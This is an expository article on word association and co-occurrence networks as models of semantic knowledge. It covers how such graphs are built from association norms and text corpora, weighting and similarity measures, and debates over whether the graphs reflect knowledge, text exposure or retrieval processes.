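# Word association networks and co-occurrence networks as models of semantic knowledge

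## How association networks and co-occurrence networks are built

Word association networks and co-occurrence networks are graphs that psychologists, linguists and computer scientists use to describe what people, and more recently language models, know about the meanings of words. Each graph consists of words, called nodes, and the lines that join them, called edges. In an association network, an edge runs from a word that an experimenter showed people (the cue) to a word they answered with (the response). In a co-occurrence network, an edge joins two words that appear near each other in text. The two kinds of network are built from different data, and every step from the data to the finished graph involves choices that affect which words are joined.

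Semantic knowledge is what a person knows about words and the things they stand for, such as that a banana is a fruit, that it is yellow, and that people in cartoons slip on the peel. It differs from memory for events, such as having eaten a banana on Tuesday. Much of semantic knowledge consists of relations of many kinds. De Deyne, Navarro and Storms (2012), in *Better explanations of lexical and semantic cognition*, treat this variety as the reason a network suits word associations, since an association can express any kind of connection between two words and so can a plain edge. But the edges have no labels, so a reader of the graph has to work out how "banana" relates to "fruit" and how it relates to "slip".

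A graph also lets researchers study pairs of words that nobody tested directly. People may never answer "accident" when they hear "blood", but the graph shows that both words lead to "red", "wound" and "hurt". Researchers also have a psychological reason to use graphs. Since the late 1960s, many psychologists have thought of recall as activation that spreads from one word to its neighbors and on to theirs, which would need a network of links between words. Using a graph to model recall does not show that anything in the head resembles it.

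### From an association task to a graph

In a free association task, a participant sees a cue and gives the first word or words that it brings to mind. A single person's answer reveals little, so experimenters give each cue to a hundred or more people and count the responses. The share of people who give a response becomes the weight of the edge between the cue and that response. Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, in *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, report that 43% of their participants answered "read" to "book" and 5.5% answered "study". They warn that these figures show only that "read" is a stronger response than "study", and that 43% does not measure the link's absolute strength.

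Three English collections supply most of the data. George Kiss, Christine Armstrong and colleagues gathered the oldest, the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus, from British students, and *G-1SJL7 Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus SR* (2017), a catalog entry for network researchers, reproduces its documentation. Kiss's team started with 200 cues from an earlier study, the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard count, and the vocabulary of Basic English, a simplified form of the language. They used the responses as new cues and repeated the process for about three rounds, until there were too many different responses to continue.

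Nelson and McEvoy began the South Florida list in 1973 because they needed to know how strongly certain words were already linked before using them in memory experiments. They added words as experiments required them, and some, they admit, out of curiosity or whim. Until the mid-1980s they tallied responses by hand from paper booklets. They accidentally collected data for more than 300 words twice because nobody could find the first set, and later used the duplicates to check the procedure's reliability.

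Small World of Words is an online project that volunteers can join from anywhere. Its English cue list includes all the South Florida cues and, like the Edinburgh list, was expanded by using responses as new cues.

| | Edinburgh | South Florida | Small World of Words (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1968–1971 | from 1973, more than half in the 1990s | 2011–2018 |
| Cues | 8,400 | 5,019 | 12,292 |
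| People per cue | 100 | 149 on average | 100 |
| Responses per person and cue | 1 | 1 | up to 3 |
| Cues per person | 100 | 100–120 | 14–18 |
| Participants | mostly undergraduates, aged 17–22 | more than 6,000, mostly students | about 84,000 volunteers, aged 16 and over |

The instructions differed as well. The Edinburgh participants wrote the first word that the cue brought to mind, as fast as they could. The Florida participants wrote the first word that was "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue, which may be one reason the Florida data contain few names of people and films. Associations also depend on place. Nelson and colleagues found substantial differences between their figures and the British ones. They suspect that Florida students respond to "apple" with "red" and "orange", and seldom with "tree" or "pie", because few of them grew up around apple trees.

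Word association studies differ most in procedure by whether they ask for one response to each cue or three. When nearly everybody gives the same first answer, a single response misses what else they know about the cue. In Small World of Words, for example, "beer" makes up 85% of first responses to "brewery". Asking for three responses adds different words. In the Dutch branch of the project, De Deyne and colleagues found that second and third responses were more varied than first ones. The risk is chaining, where participants respond to their own previous answer instead of the cue. Someone who has just said "moon" to "sun", for instance, is more likely to say "star" next. Nelson and colleagues kept to one response partly to avoid this. In the English data, strong statistical evidence of chaining appears in only about 1% of the combinations of cue, first response and second response, so the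 problem looks modest.

The current English data on Small World of Words' *Research resources* page were released in 2018. The newest addition there, from April 2026, is German. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,877 cues, with 55 participants kept for each.

Before turning such a collection into a graph, researchers correct the spelling of the responses and merge variants. For example, Nelson and McEvoy counted "men" together with "man" when both were answers to "woman", and the German team used a language model to correct the last few percent of misspellings. Skipping this step leaves odd nodes in the graph, such as the blank answer in Netzschleuder's *word_assoc* (2020), one public version of the Edinburgh graph.

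Researchers then decide whether to keep responses that only one person gave. The South Florida group left these out of its main counts because whenever it retested a word, a completely different set of one-off responses appeared. Small World of Words keeps them. They are individually unreliable but tend to make sense. For example, one-off Dutch responses to "language" included "Swedish" and "body language". In the English collection, they account for more than half of the distinct words but under 3% of the responses, so leaving them out removes many edges but very little of the total weight.

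Each edge in an association network points from cue to response, and the strengths in the two directions can differ a lot. In the South Florida data, 17 of 143 people answered "capability" to "ability", a strength of 0.119, while 35 of 124 answered "ability" to "capability", or 0.282. Across all pairs tested both ways, the correlation between forward and backward strength is only 0.29. Some researchers still ignore direction because many network measures are simpler without it.

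The last step is to remove responses that were never cues. These words can have incoming edges but no outgoing ones, because participants were never asked to respond to them. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, started with 10,021 English cues, discarded every response outside that list, and then kept the largest set of words in which each can be reached from every other by following the direction of the edges. The resulting network had 10,014 nodes and retained 84% of the original responses. Each word had outgoing edges to 92 others on average, ranging from 12 for "done" to 169 for "control".

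Restricting the network to cue words removes fewer responses when the cue list is longer. In the full English collection, 87% of responses are also cues, compared with 67% in the smaller German one. The loss also varies by word. In a graph of first responses from the full English collection, "ache" keeps all of its responses and "pituitary" keeps 11%. Anyone comparing the neighborhoods of two words in such a graph should check that both lost a similar share of their responses.

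### From a text to a graph

A co-occurrence network starts from a corpus, a large body of text. De Deyne and colleagues wanted a corpus that resembled the language a person encounters in a lifetime, so they combined film subtitles; a balanced collection of American fiction, journalism and speech; web pages from four English-speaking countries; and the simplified-English Wikipedia. The combined text had 2.16 billion words. They removed very common function words such as "the" and every word that occurred fewer than 300 times, which left 65,632 different words.

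The next step is to choose a rule for which words count as appearing together. *How to define co-occurrence in different domains of study?* (Roche, 2019) compares several rules on the sentence "With climate change the water cycle is expected to undergo significant change." If only adjacent words count, the pairs include "climate change" and "water cycle", but also "change the". Allowing up to two words in between adds the informative pair "cycle expected" and the uninformative pair "climate the". A grammatical rule that accepts only an adjective with its noun or one noun with another gives three informative pairs ("climate change", "water cycle" and "significant change") but misses "cycle expected". Other researchers link every pair of words in a sentence, or link a verb to its subject and object no matter how far apart they are.

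No single definition of co-occurrence is correct, and the choice of definition affects the resulting network. Narrow windows of one to three words on either side tend to reflect grammatical relationships, while wider windows tend to reflect topic. De Deyne and colleagues used a window that gave nearby words more weight than distant ones. Some co-occurrence networks have little to do with meaning. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień, 2024) reviews networks of adjacent words whose structure helps to classify texts by style.

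The raw counts favor frequent words, which appear near everything. To correct for this, researchers compare the number of times two words meet with the number that chance alone would produce. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, does it with a logarithm:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the share of all word pairs in the corpus made up of $x$ and $y$, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the shares that contain each word. A PMI of 0 means that the words co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence.

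In an invented example, a corpus yields 1,000,000 word pairs. "Banana" occurs in 200 of them, "yellow" in 5,000 and "peel" in 100. "Banana" and "yellow" would occur together 200 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 time by chance. They occur together twice, so their PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. "Banana" and "peel" would occur together 0.02 times by chance. They occur together ten times, which is 500 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 500, or about 9. Now suppose that an experimenter gives "banana" to 100 people, and that 24 say "yellow" and 8 say "peel".

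| Neighbor of "banana" | Meetings in text | PMI | Responses from 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| peel | 10 | about 9 | 8 |

In the co-occurrence network, "peel" is a closer neighbor than "yellow", by both raw count and PMI. In the association network, "yellow" is closer, with three times as many responses as "peel". Writers seldom mention a color that every reader takes for granted, but participants in an association task are not informing a reader, so they have no such reason to leave it out.

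PMI has two problems. If two words never co-occur, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. And if the count expected by chance is only 0.02, a count of zero is poor evidence that the words co-occur less often than chance. Positive PMI (PPMI) sets every negative value to zero, so it does not measure whether words co-occur less often than chance.

PMI also overrates rare words. If a misspelling occurs once in the invented corpus, next to "banana", the number of co-occurrences expected by chance is 0.0002 and the actual number is 1. The PMI is then log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3, which is higher than the PMI for "peel". Researchers therefore drop rare words before calculating PMI, and De Deyne and colleagues also applied a discount that lowers the weights of the rare words that remain. To get a manageable number of edges, a researcher can then delete every edge below a threshold.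 There is no standard threshold, and a looser one can turn a sparse graph into a dense one.

PPMI also works on association data. Chance is then measured by a response's share of all responses to all cues, so a word that people give to nearly every cue loses weight. In the banana example, if "yellow" made up 0.2% of all responses in the collection and "peel" 0.02% (invented figures again), "yellow" would be 120 times as common after "banana" as overall, and "peel" 400 times. Their PPMI values would be about 6.9 and 8.6, so "peel" would come first in the association network as well. Some of the apparent disagreement between two networks can therefore come from the weights, and a fair comparison applies the same weighting to both.

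### Direct co-occurrence, shared context and word embeddings

Text contains two kinds of evidence that words are related. The first is direct co-occurrence, as when "bee" and "honey" appear near each other. The second is shared context. "Bee" and "wasp" may seldom appear in the same sentence, but both appear near "sting", "nest" and "buzz". An edge in a co-occurrence network records only direct co-occurrence. Finding shared context requires comparing the neighbors of "bee" with those of "wasp".

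The usual way is to write the counts as a table with one row per word and one column per possible neighbor, so that each word's row is a list of its edge weights. Two words share contexts to the extent that their rows have large values in the same columns. Cosine similarity measures this. For two words with rows $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

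where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights that the two words have in column $i$. The top of the fraction grows whenever both words have weight in the same column. The bottom divides out the overall size of each row, so that a word with plenty of data does not look similar to everything. With weights that are never negative, the result lies between 0 for rows with nothing in common and 1 for rows with the same proportions.

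The same comparison works with association data. The invented responses to "banana" were "yellow" at 0.24 and "peel" at 0.08. If people answer "lemon" with "yellow" at 0.30 and "sour" at 0.25, the two words share only "yellow", and the numerator is 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072. The lengths of the two rows are about 0.253 and 0.391, so the cosine is about 0.73. "Banana" and "lemon" are close by this measure, although nobody in the example gave either word as a response to the other.

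In a real table of this sort, built from the 65,632 words that De Deyne and colleagues kept, each word has a row of 65,632 numbers, nearly all zero. A word embedding replaces that row with a short list, typically a few hundred numbers. Singular value decomposition produces the list algebraically, by finding the small set of columns that best reconstructs the full table. The program word2vec learns the list through prediction. It slides a window along the text, predicts the middle word from the words around it, and adjusts its numbers after each prediction. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. De Deyne and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 10 words and lists of 100 to 500 numbers, and kept the settings that worked best.

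The compression is useful because it fills in gaps. If "bee" never appeared near "swarm" in the corpus but "wasp" and "hornet" did, the embeddings will still tend to place "bee" near such contexts. The compression also loses information, because nobody can tell from two embeddings alone whether the words ever appeared side by side. A high cosine between embeddings mostly reflects shared context, so a graph that joins words with high cosines differs from a co-occurrence network, even when both come from the same text.

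The same compression works on free-association responses. Aeschbach and colleagues start from a table of German cues and responses, apply PPMI, shorten the rows by singular value decomposition, and compute the cosines between them. They can then draw a network from those similarities or directly from the original responses. Both count as free-association networks, but an edge in the first means that people respond to two cues in similar ways, while an edge in the second means that one word is a response to the other.

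### Indirect paths

Cosine similarity on a table of edge weights uses only each word's direct edges. A chain of several edges can also connect two words. In the South Florida data, "ability" leads to "competence" with a strength of 0.06, and "competence" leads to "capability" with 0.08. Multiplying these gives the two-step route a strength of 0.0048, which adds very little to the direct edge's 0.119. But Nelson and colleagues found pairs for which the two-step routes together outweigh the direct edge, and most pairs of words have no direct edge.

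Random-walk relatedness takes in paths of every length. Imagine a walker who stands on a word and moves to one of its neighbors at random, choosing strong edges more often than weak ones, and then does the same from there. Two words are related to the extent that many short paths lead the walker from one to the other. The formula is

$$G=\sum_{r=0}^{\infty}(\alpha P)^r=(I-\alpha P)^{-1}$$

$P$ is a square table with one row and one column per word. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a walker on word $i$ steps to word $j$. It equals the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$ divided by the total weight of all edges that leave $i$, so every row adds up to 1. Multiplying the table by itself gives $P^2$, the probabilities of getting from one word to another in exactly two steps, and $P^r$ gives the probabilities for $r$ steps.

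The damping parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A path of $r$ steps gets the weight $\alpha^r$, so longer paths count for less, and their weight falls faster when $\alpha$ is smaller. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.75, a path of one step is weighted by 0.75, two steps by 0.56 and ten steps by about 0.06. $I$ is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and represents the path of zero steps, where the walker stays at the starting word. Each entry of the resulting matrix $G$ is the sum of all the paths from one word to another after damping.

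The right-hand side gives the sum without adding infinitely many terms. Multiplying $I+\alpha P+\alpha^2P^2+\dots$ by $(I-\alpha P)$ cancels every term except $I$, so the sum is the inverse of $(I-\alpha P)$, which is what the exponent −1 means. This requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. Each row of $(\alpha P)^r$ adds up to $\alpha^r$, which then shrinks toward zero as the paths get longer. If $\alpha$ were 1, every path length would contribute equally and the sum would not converge.

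De Deyne and colleagues next apply PPMI to $G$ to remove the random walk's bias towards well-connected words, which it keeps reaching wherever it starts. They then compare two words by the cosine between their rows. The word "tiger" had 92 different responses in their data, and the walk added more than 500 further connections. The strongest included "zebra", "cheetah", "claws", "cougar" and "carnivore", none of which any participant had given as a response to "tiger". This is a large gain for a dataset in which fewer than 1% of the possible edges exist, but the added connections are inferred from the graph rather than observed.

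### Measures of a network's shape

The degree of a word is its number of edges, and a hub is a word whose degree is far above the average. If the edges have a direction, in-degree counts those that point to the word and out-degree counts those that leave it. In an association network, a high in-degree shows that many cues lead people to the word, while a high out-degree shows that people give many different responses when the word is the cue.

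Published mean degrees depend on how links are counted. Netzschleuder gives the Edinburgh network a mean degree of 13.5, while *G-1SJL7 Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus SR* gives 28, although the underlying files are almost the same. Netzschleuder counts each directed link once, at the word it leaves, and the other catalog counts it at both ends.

Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two words, and researchers usually report its average over all pairs. In a directed graph the route must follow the arrows, so the route from "ability" to "banana" may be longer than the route back.

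The clustering coefficient measures how often a word's neighbors are neighbors of each other. If "banana" has edges to "yellow", "peel" and "monkey", three edges are possible among those neighbors. If only one exists, the coefficient for "banana" is 1/3. Some researchers average this figure over all words, while others pool all the triangles in the graph and compute one ratio. The two methods can give different values for the same network.

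A community is a set of words with many edges among themselves and relatively few to other words. Programs find communities by trying different groupings and keeping one that places an unusually large share of the edges inside the groups. Aeschbach and colleagues used one such program, the Louvain algorithm, to sort their German cues into communities. The number and size of the communities depend on the program and its settings, so the boundaries are less reliable than the broad grouping.

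All these figures depend on how the network was built. A lower threshold raises degrees and shortens paths. Linking every pair of words in a sentence makes a triangle of any three of them, which raises the clustering coefficient whatever the words mean. Similar values for an association network and a co-occurrence network are therefore weak evidence that the two networks contain the same relations.

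### Terms for language models

Researchers also give cues to language models and search inside the models for traces of co-occurrence. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network learns by predicting the next token in trillions of words of text, while training adjusts its numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This makes it a better assistant, but its final probabilities no longer reflect only the text it was first trained on.

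A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, such as an instruction to name the first three words that come to mind for "banana". To produce an answer, a program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The sampling temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. If the model assigns each candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of picking it at temperature $T$ is

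$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that "yellow" is twice as probable as "fruit" at a temperature of 1. It is then four times as probable at 0.5, and only about 1.4 times as probable at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the program picks the most probable word almost every time, so repeating a cue a hundred times produces almost no variation in the answers. Response counts from a model therefore depend on a setting that has no obvious counterpart in a human experiment.

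A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every word in the text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state is close to an ordinary word embedding, which is the same for every use of a word. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so after a few layers "bank" has a different hidden state beside "river" than beside "loan". Researchers can compute cosines between hidden states just as they do between embeddings, but they first have to choose a layer and a sentence to put the word in, and either choice can change which words count as its neighbors.

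## Three views of what the networks represent

An edge from "banana" to "yellow" in an association network records how many people answered "yellow" when given the word "banana", but researchers disagree about what else it shows. Some read it as evidence of what those people know about bananas. Others think it reflects the language people have heard and read, so a suitable body of text would contain much the same information. Still others see it as the result of a search through memory, which depends on how people search as well as what they have stored. We can call these the knowledge view, the text view and the retrieval view, although many researchers accept parts of more than one.

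### The knowledge view

De Deyne and colleagues start from the linguist John Taylor's 2012 distinction between two senses of "language". In the external sense, a language is all the utterances a community of speakers makes, while in the internal sense it is the knowledge in the speakers' brains. A corpus is a sample of utterances, so a co-occurrence network describes language in the external sense. They propose that associations approximate language in the internal sense, relying on the psychologists James Deese and Lorand Szalay, who used word associations in the 1960s and 1970s to study what words mean to people.

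The distinction matters because, as De Deyne and colleagues argue, utterances are not a faithful copy of knowledge: people speak in order to tell each other things. In their example, nearly every listener knows that bananas are yellow, so speakers usually leave the color out, though they may mention that a banana is green. As a result, "yellow" and "banana" appear together relatively rarely in text, even though "yellow" is a very strong associate of "banana". The same should hold for other familiar properties, because the better known a fact is, the less reason people have to state it. A larger corpus would not correct the imbalance, since the additional writers would have the same reason to leave these properties out.

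The argument covers only what listeners can fill in for themselves, so it gives no reason to expect that text will under-record "peel" or "monkey". Even if "banana" and "yellow" rarely occur together, the corpus may still contain evidence of the color. A program that compares contexts may find that writers use "banana" much as they use "lemon", and infer "yellow" from that similarity. The yellow banana is therefore a strong argument against using direct co-occurrence to measure how closely people connect two words, but a weaker one against text as a source of knowledge.

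De Deyne and colleagues also argue that associations draw on experience outside language. They cite a brain-imaging study by William Simmons and colleagues (2008), which found activity in areas linked to imagery while people did word association tasks. Someone who hears "banana" may picture one and answer "yellow." The scans fit this account but do not prove it, since people might also form the picture after thinking of the word "yellow."

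The same reasoning applies to feelings. Wettler and Rapp, in *Computation of Word Associations Based on the Co-Occurences of Words* (1993), reprint some of the responses that 1,008 Minnesota students gave in 1952. Of these students, 113 responded to "baby" with "cry" and 21 with "cute". People who have spent time with a baby could give either answer without learning it from text. But writers also describe babies as cute, so we can't tell from the response alone where a student got it.

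If images and feelings do contribute, they would help explain why association networks can work well with relatively little data. De Deyne and colleagues' network has about 267 responses per word, yet it agreed with human judgments of meaning better than models trained on their far larger text corpus. De Deyne and colleagues take this as a sign that associations draw on properties that text does not encode.

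The internal language in such a network combines short contributions from tens of thousands of volunteers. It is therefore better evidence for what English speakers typically know than for how words are arranged in any one person's memory.

### The text view

The text view grew out of an old principle in psychology. "Objects once experienced together tend to become associated in the imagination," William James wrote in 1890, and he called this the law of association by contiguity. Wettler and Rapp turn it into a learning rule for words. Let $a_{ij}$ be the strength of a person's association from word $i$ to word $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time the person meets word $i$, the strength changes:

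$$a_{ij}\leftarrow\begin{cases}a_{ij}+\theta\,(1-a_{ij}) & \text{if word } j \text{ is nearby}\\ a_{ij}-\theta\,a_{ij} & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The learning rate $\theta$ sets the step size. With a rate of 0.1 and a current strength of 0.2, meeting "bee" near "honey" raises the association to 0.28, and meeting "bee" without "honey" lowers it to 0.18. The strength stops drifting when the average gain equals the average loss. If $p$ is the share of occurrences of $i$ that have $j$ nearby, this happens when $p(1-a_{ij})=(1-p)a_{ij}$, which gives $a_{ij}=p$. If "honey" appears near 5% of the occurrences of "bee", the association settles around 0.05. A researcher can estimate this share by counting words in a corpus, without simulating the learning.

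Wettler and Rapp add a second assumption, that people can say or write only the words that their associations bring to mind. Text is then both the source of associations and their product. Bel Enguix, Rapp and Zock (2014), in *How Well Can a Corpus-Derived Co-Occurrence Network Simulate Human Associative Behavior?*, accept that this sounds circular, but reply that people learn associations from earlier language and those associations shape later language. The yellow banana is a problem for this assumption, because people need not say every word that comes to mind, even if every word they say first comes to mind by association.

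The plain learning rule also makes bad predictions. Like raw counts, it favors common words, so "the" comes out among the strongest associates of almost every cue. To correct this, Wettler and Rapp divide by a power of the response's overall frequency:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{p(j\mid i)}{p(j)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p(j\mid i)$ is the share $p$ from the learning rule, and $p(j)$ is how common word $j$ is in the corpus. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the rule unchanged, while an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the ratio whose logarithm is PMI. They got the best predictions with an $\alpha$ of 0.66. They attribute this to the association task, which they say encourages people to give responses specific to the cue. Even this simple account of learning therefore needs an assumption about how people retrieve their answers.

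Contiguity does not explain how people come to connect words they have never met together. Landauer and Dumais, in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), argue that shared context does. The problem in the title is that people know more than they seem to have had the chance to learn. Landauer and Dumais estimate that older American schoolchildren learn 10 to 15 words a day, mostly from reading. But a child reads about 50 paragraphs a day, and studies of reading find that children learn about one new word for every 20 paragraphs, which accounts for only 2.5 words a day. Landauer and Dumais propose that children gain the rest indirectly, because each paragraph also improves their knowledge of words that are not in it.

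Landauer and Dumais explain the mechanism with an analogy about estimating distances. Jack estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from house B and 5 from house C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He tells Jill these figures and adds that all three houses stand on one straight road. On a straight line, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, so his estimates contain errors. Jill changes them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9, using all three figures to correct each one. Their model, latent semantic analysis (LSA), treats words in a similar way. It takes a table of words and the passages they appear in, and uses singular value decomposition to compress each word's row to about 300 numbers. Because there are so few numbers, the model's estimate for one pair of words has to fit its evidence about all the others.

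Landauer and Dumais trained LSA on 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, then tested it on 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign applicants to American colleges. LSA answered 64.4% correctly, and the applicants averaged 64.5%. Corrected for guessing, LSA scored 52.5%, compared with 15.8% for the same table without compression. They also estimated that once the model has been trained on about as much text as an older schoolchild has encountered, about three quarters of its information about an average word comes from data about other words.

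Landauer and Dumais conclude that text alone contains much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions, and they regard this modest claim as well supported. They also suggest, more radically, that people acquire knowledge in general by a process with effects similar to LSA's. Neither claim favors a plain co-occurrence network, since most of what LSA learned came from combining evidence across many words.

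Compression may matter less than Landauer and Dumais thought. In *The Computation of Word Associations* (2002), Rapp scored 69% on the same 80 questions without compression, by comparing words' neighbors in a corpus of 100 million words. He suspects that compression mainly makes up for a shortage of data. More generally, the cognitive scientist Max Louwerse, in *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* (2011), credits LSA's success more to regularities in language than to the algorithm.

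Louwerse also answers the argument from imagery. People talk about a world they see and touch, so the patterns in their language reflect perception, and a person who relied on those patterns could seem to be consulting a mental picture. Landauer and Dumais found a pattern of this kind with numerals. When they mapped the similarities between the digits 1 to 9 that LSA had learned from text alone, the main dimension put the digits in numerical order, with gaps that shrank roughly as they would on a logarithmic scale. The time people take to say which of two digits is larger follows the same scale. However, Louwerse's later article *Knowing the Meaning of a Word by the Linguistic and Perceptual Company* describes cognition as both symbolic and embodied, meaning that it uses bodily experience as well as relations among words.

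Text has practical advantages too. A corpus supplies data on any word that appears in it often enough, whereas an association network covers only the cues that participants were given. As Bel Enguix and colleagues point out, researchers can also choose texts from one period or on one topic, for example to compare what people associate with a politician before and after a scandal. The larger advantage is theoretical, in that a text model includes an account of where its connections came from. It also contains no answers from psychology experiments, so it cannot predict responses to "bee" by looking up how other people responded.

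De Deyne and colleagues object that text models learn from far more language than a person does. Besides their own corpus of 2.16 billion words, they tested other researchers' embeddings, trained on up to 840 billion words. By the figures in Landauer and Dumais's paper, a fifth-grader who reads for 21 minutes a day at 165 words per minute reads about 1.3 million words a year. Three hours of speech a day, at 120 words per minute, would add about 7.9 million. At that combined rate, a person would need about 235 years to encounter 2.16 billion words, and more than 90,000 years to encounter 840 billion. De Deyne and colleagues doubt that a model can support claims about how people acquire language if it needs billions of words and still does worse than a few hundred associations per cue.

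This is a good objection to some versions of the text view. It applies less to Landauer and Dumais, who asked for corpora of the size and kind that people encounter, and whose 4.6 million words come to less than four years of the fifth-grader's reading. It applies more to Louwerse, who argues that simple counts of direct co-occurrence can explain many findings that others had attributed to shared context. According to Gruenenfelder, Recchia and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Theoretic Properties of Networks Based on Word Association Norms*, this holds only when the corpus is large enough. Word counts also leave out the gestures, visible objects and corrections that accompany speech and give a child more evidence. And the objection is about learning, so a corpus too large for anyone to read could still contain the relations that people know.

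### The retrieval view

In *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* (2015), Jones, Hills and Todd object to using association data as a model of memory. They were replying to researchers who had used an association network to explain how people list animals from memory. The data are counts of answers, and a person has to search memory and settle on a word to produce each one. Free association is therefore a behavior that a theory of memory should explain, and "not a pure readout of the structure of semantic memory".

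Gruenenfelder and colleagues show what a retrieval process might look like. They start with a measure $g_{ij}$ of how closely cue $i$ and response $j$ are related in memory, and use a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce to turn it into a probability of answering $j$:

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{b_j\,g_{ij}}{\sum_k b_k\,g_{ik}},\qquad b_j=(\log f_j)^w$$

Here $f_j$ is how often the response occurs in the corpus, and $w$ sets how strongly people favor common words. In an invented example, "banana" has a relatedness of 0.5 to "plantain", which occurs 100 times, and 0.4 to "fruit", which occurs 10,000 times. If these are the only possible answers, the responses depend on $w$ as follows.

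| Preference for common words ($w$) | "plantain" | "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 24% | 76% |

The contents of memory are the same in every row, but the stronger edge in the association network changes from "plantain" to "fruit". Different memories can also produce the same responses, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to infer memory from responses alone. A result of 24% and 76% could come from this memory with a strong preference for common words, or from a memory in which "fruit" is about three times as close to "banana" as "plantain" is, with no such preference.

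Jones and colleagues call the use of behavior as a stand-in for memory a "Turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. In their example, from research on sentences, people find it easy to imagine using a newspaper to protect their face from the wind, and hard to imagine using a matchbook. Two psychologists argued that their theory predicted this difference and that LSA could not. But the theory's predictions came from ratings of how sensible the sentences were, made by the same people whose judgments it was supposed to predict. A model built this way can be very accurate without explaining anything. It may also look simpler than its rivals, because researchers have ways to penalize a model for complicated processes but not for complexity in its input data.

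The South Florida researchers had also urged caution about their own collection. Jones and colleagues quote them as writing that "we know little about the representations and processes involved" in free association.

Text models have the opposite weakness. Their designers describe in detail how the model learns, but then compare its output with human answers by taking a cosine, which doesn't explain how people answer. Jones and colleagues want text models to include a process for answering as well. They still prefer to start from a text model because it at least explains how "dog" and "cat" become similar in memory, though they acknowledge that the model they use may be wrong. They therefore agree with the text view about where knowledge comes from, but deny that either graph alone represents memory.

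People may also have more than one store to search. Gruenenfelder and colleagues argue that people switch between a network of direct associations and a representation based on shared context, because only a mixture of the two reproduced the shape of the South Florida network. They suggest, more tentatively, that people rely on direct associations for concrete words and on shared context for abstract ones. They also discuss De Deyne and Storms's earlier proposal that first responses come from quick access to linguistic knowledge and later ones from slower access to concepts. If so, a network that pools three responses per person mixes the results of two kinds of search. De Deyne and Storms are also among the main defenders of associations as evidence of knowledge, which shows how far the views overlap.

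Taken too far, the retrieval view would rule out all evidence about memory, because all of it comes from something people do. This includes text, since writing is also behavior and, on Wettler and Rapp's account, depends on the same associations. The evidence is weaker the more the process behind the data resembles the process behind the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Association responses are therefore poor evidence about another task in which people produce one word after another, but better evidence about a task that makes different demands.

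### Questions that separate the views

The views lead to different expectations about which relations each network contains. If De Deyne and colleagues are right, obvious properties such as the color of a banana should be common in association networks and rare among direct co-occurrences. Defenders of the text view can accept this and still expect many of the missing properties to be recoverable from the contexts that words share.

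Predicting people's responses from a corpus and counting the matches is one way to test whether text yields human associations. A poor score may mean either that the corpus lacks the information or that the rule for turning counts into answers is wrong, as it was when the rule predicted "the".

Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a network successfully predicts human judgments. De Deyne and colleagues take the success of association networks to suggest that people consult such a network when they judge how similar two words are. On the retrieval view, some of that success may come from processes that word association and similarity judgment share. A high correlation is therefore not enough to decide whether the graph is a store of knowledge or a record of behavior. Researchers also need tasks that draw on the same knowledge in different ways, or models that combine the same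 store with different processes.

The answers may differ for a system trained only on text. Such a system has never seen a banana, and the objection from corpus size does not apply because it did learn from billions of words. A co-occurrence network built from its training text would describe what it learned from, including the writers' omissions. A researcher can also give the system cues and build an association network from its responses. Those responses depend on the prompt and the sampling temperature, so it is also hard to separate what is stored from how it is retrieved in machines.

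## Which relations between words each network contains

"Rabbit" is connected to "carrot" because rabbits eat carrots, and to "hare" because a hare is a similar animal. Networks can contain these two kinds of connection in very different proportions, depending on whether the edges come from words that appear together, words that appear in similar contexts, or people's word association responses.

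### Kinds of relation

Linguists call two words syntagmatically related if they combine in a sentence, as "captain" and "ship" do, and paradigmatically related if one can replace the other, as "boss" can replace "captain". *A Complex Network Approach to Distributional Semantic Models* (Utsumi, 2015) connects this distinction with two kinds of evidence in text, direct co-occurrence and shared context. "Bath" and "towel" appear together more often than they would by chance, because "bath towel" is a common phrase. "Student" and "pupil" seldom appear together, but both can appear with words such as "teacher", "scold" and "classroom". Direct co-occurrence should therefore tend to reveal syntagmatic relations, while shared context should tend to reveal paradigmatic ones.

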